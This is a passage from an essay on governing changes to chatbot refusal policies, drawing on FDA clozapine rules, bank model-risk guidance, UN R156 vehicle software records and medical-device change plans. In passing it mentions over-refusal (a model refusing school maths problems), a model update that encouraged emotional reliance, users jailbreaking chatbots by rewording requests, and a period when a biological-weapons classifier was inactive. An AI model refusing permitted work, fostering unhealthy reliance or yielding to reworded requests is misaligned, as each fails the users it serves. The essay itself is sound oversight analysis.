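Those advisers met on 19 November 2024 and voted 14 to 1 that the reporting requirement was not necessary for safe use. They also voted 14 to 1 against compulsory education for health professionals. According to Healio, the psychiatrist Walter Dunn cast the only vote for each requirement. Psychiatric News (2024) quotes another adviser, the epidemiologist Sascha Dublin, who hoped for ways to support monitoring without "a punitive and technocratic approach".

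The FDA removed the restriction in two steps. Its *Information on Clozapine* records that from 24 February 2025 the agency no longer expected anyone to take part in the programme, which formally ended on 13 June. The FDA still recommends blood tests at the intervals in the prescribing information. The drug keeps its most prominent warning and has a new guide for patients, and doctors and patients can still report side effects. However, the announcement does not specify how many cases would lead the FDA to reinstate the programme.

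The clozapine case supports loosening a restriction when another safeguard can replace it, as doctors replaced the central check. A person who asks a chatbot about an overdose may have no doctor involved, so replacing a refusal with a warning would protect them much less.

The FDA also had different evidence from a chatbot developer's. It had decades of data on the harm the drug could do, but its announcement did not estimate how many patients had gone without treatment because of the programme. A chatbot developer can count refusals but usually not injuries. The developer can still have its advisers vote in public, as the FDA did. OpenAI left users to learn from a newspaper that its advisers had objected to the adult mode.

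### Independent review in banks

Banks use statistical models for decisions such as whom to lend to, and a faulty model can lose them a lot of money. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on these models in April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who understand the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough influence in the organisation to get it changed.

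AI companies often have reviewers with only some of these qualities. The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off had the expertise, and the wellbeing council had some independence as well, but neither group had enough influence to stop a plan the company favoured.

Banks normally validate a model before first using it. Guidance for banks lets the timing of later validations depend on how often and how much the model changes, so not every revision needs a full new validation. Using a model for a new purpose calls for extra analysis. If the need is urgent, a bank can start using a model before validation is complete, as long as it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. A similar exception for AI developers would have allowed OpenAI's late-night edit to GPT-4o's system prompt, followed by a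 review.

After release, banks compare a model's predictions with what happened, such as whether borrowers repaid their loans. If the model predicts poorly, they can adjust it, recalibrate it or build a new one. The guidance does not mention going back to the previous version.

These are recommendations, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from them. They are aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also exclude generative AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", so they would not cover a bank's customer chatbot if it used a large language model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced plans to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

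### Version records for cars

Carmakers can now change the software that controls steering or braking after selling the car. *UN Regulation No. 156*, from 2021, sets rules for these updates. An approval authority certifies the manufacturer's system for managing updates. For each update, the manufacturer must then determine and record whether it affects any part of the car that needed official approval.

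Each approved system can have its own software identification number. UL Solutions, a testing company, gives the example of steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79. The steering number begins with "RX79", followed by the manufacturer's code for that version of the software. If an update fails or is interrupted, the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state.

The regulation is still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* reports that a UN forum adopted a revised version by 42 votes to none, and that in 2026 officials were still discussing how to interpret it. Their discussions included a proposal to stop requiring manufacturers to declare version changes at every update.

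An AI developer could easily adopt the numbering by giving its refusal policy a separate number for each sensitive subject, such as self-harm or biological weapons, and changing that number whenever a change to the model, system prompt or classifier affects the subject. If it stored the number with each conversation, an investigator could see which rules had applied to a harmful answer. The number would have to come from the settings actually running. Stored conversations would then have shown that Anthropic's contractor platforms ran for 11 months without an active biological weapons classifier.

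The developer would also have to check every update, including general upgrades, against every sensitive subject. GPT-5.4, for example, was a general upgrade that unexpectedly encouraged emotional reliance more often.

The rule on restoring the previous state is less useful because it deals with updates that fail to install properly. A looser refusal policy can install perfectly and still lead the model to give dangerous answers.

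### Where the comparison breaks down

A medical device has a defined use, and a change control plan has to stay within it. The FDA considers most changes to a device's stated uses too hard to assess in advance. But a general chatbot has no list of stated uses, and loosening its refusal policy deliberately adds new uses. Under a strict reading of the device rules, many loosenings would need full review. So would most model upgrades, because a plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement" (*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, 2026).

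Outcomes are also easier to measure in the other industries. A hospital can check whether a patient was unstable when the alarm sounded, and a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. A chatbot developer usually has only graded answers to judge by. But device makers also struggle to track performance after release. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event.

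The most serious difference is that some users try to defeat a chatbot's limits. They reword a request until the model answers, whereas a skin lesion does not change its appearance to get past the software. A test result can therefore go out of date within days if someone publishes a new jailbreak. Banks face a similar problem because money launderers adapt to the models that detect them, but a launderer usually cannot try hundreds of variations in an afternoon and see each result immediately.

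Despite these objections, the procedure can still work when the measures have to be different. A developer can list the permitted changes, set the margin before testing, give an independent reviewer the power to stop a release, and record each version without knowing what happened to every user. It can also treat one subject as if it were a device with a defined use. For example, questions about medicine safety are narrow enough for a list of permitted requests and a representative set of test prompts.

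This reply works well for the medicine example but poorly for weapons. For a subject that attracts determined attackers, approval should expire after a few months or as soon as a serious new jailbreak appears, and the developer should then repeat the tests with current attack methods. Even so, passing would show only that the model resisted the attacks the testers knew about. A formal certificate could do harm here if the developer removed a separate safeguard because of it.

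### The cost of formal review

Formal review delays answers, as a slow staged release does. During a 13-week review of the medicine change, people who are not in crisis would miss about 127,000 answers, though the review would also prevent about 520 answers to people in crisis. Approving a plan once, instead of reviewing each step separately, avoids repeating this delay.

But few device makers have taken up that option. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorised in the US from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, probably because it used a different list. The researchers behind the lower figure could not say what was holding manufacturers back. Writing a plan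 may take more work than it saves unless a company expects to make several similar changes.

Regulators have reduced paperwork where they thought it did too little good. The FDA ended the clozapine programme partly for this reason, and the new bank guidance ties the amount of checking to the model's importance. The EU's AI Act also exempts changes to high-risk systems from a new assessment if the provider defined them in advance, although *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not say how detailed the definition must be.

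An AI developer should therefore reserve full plans for the few subjects where a bad answer can cause serious harm. A correction that stops the model from refusing school maths problems needs a test and an entry in the change record, but it should not have to wait for an outside reviewer.
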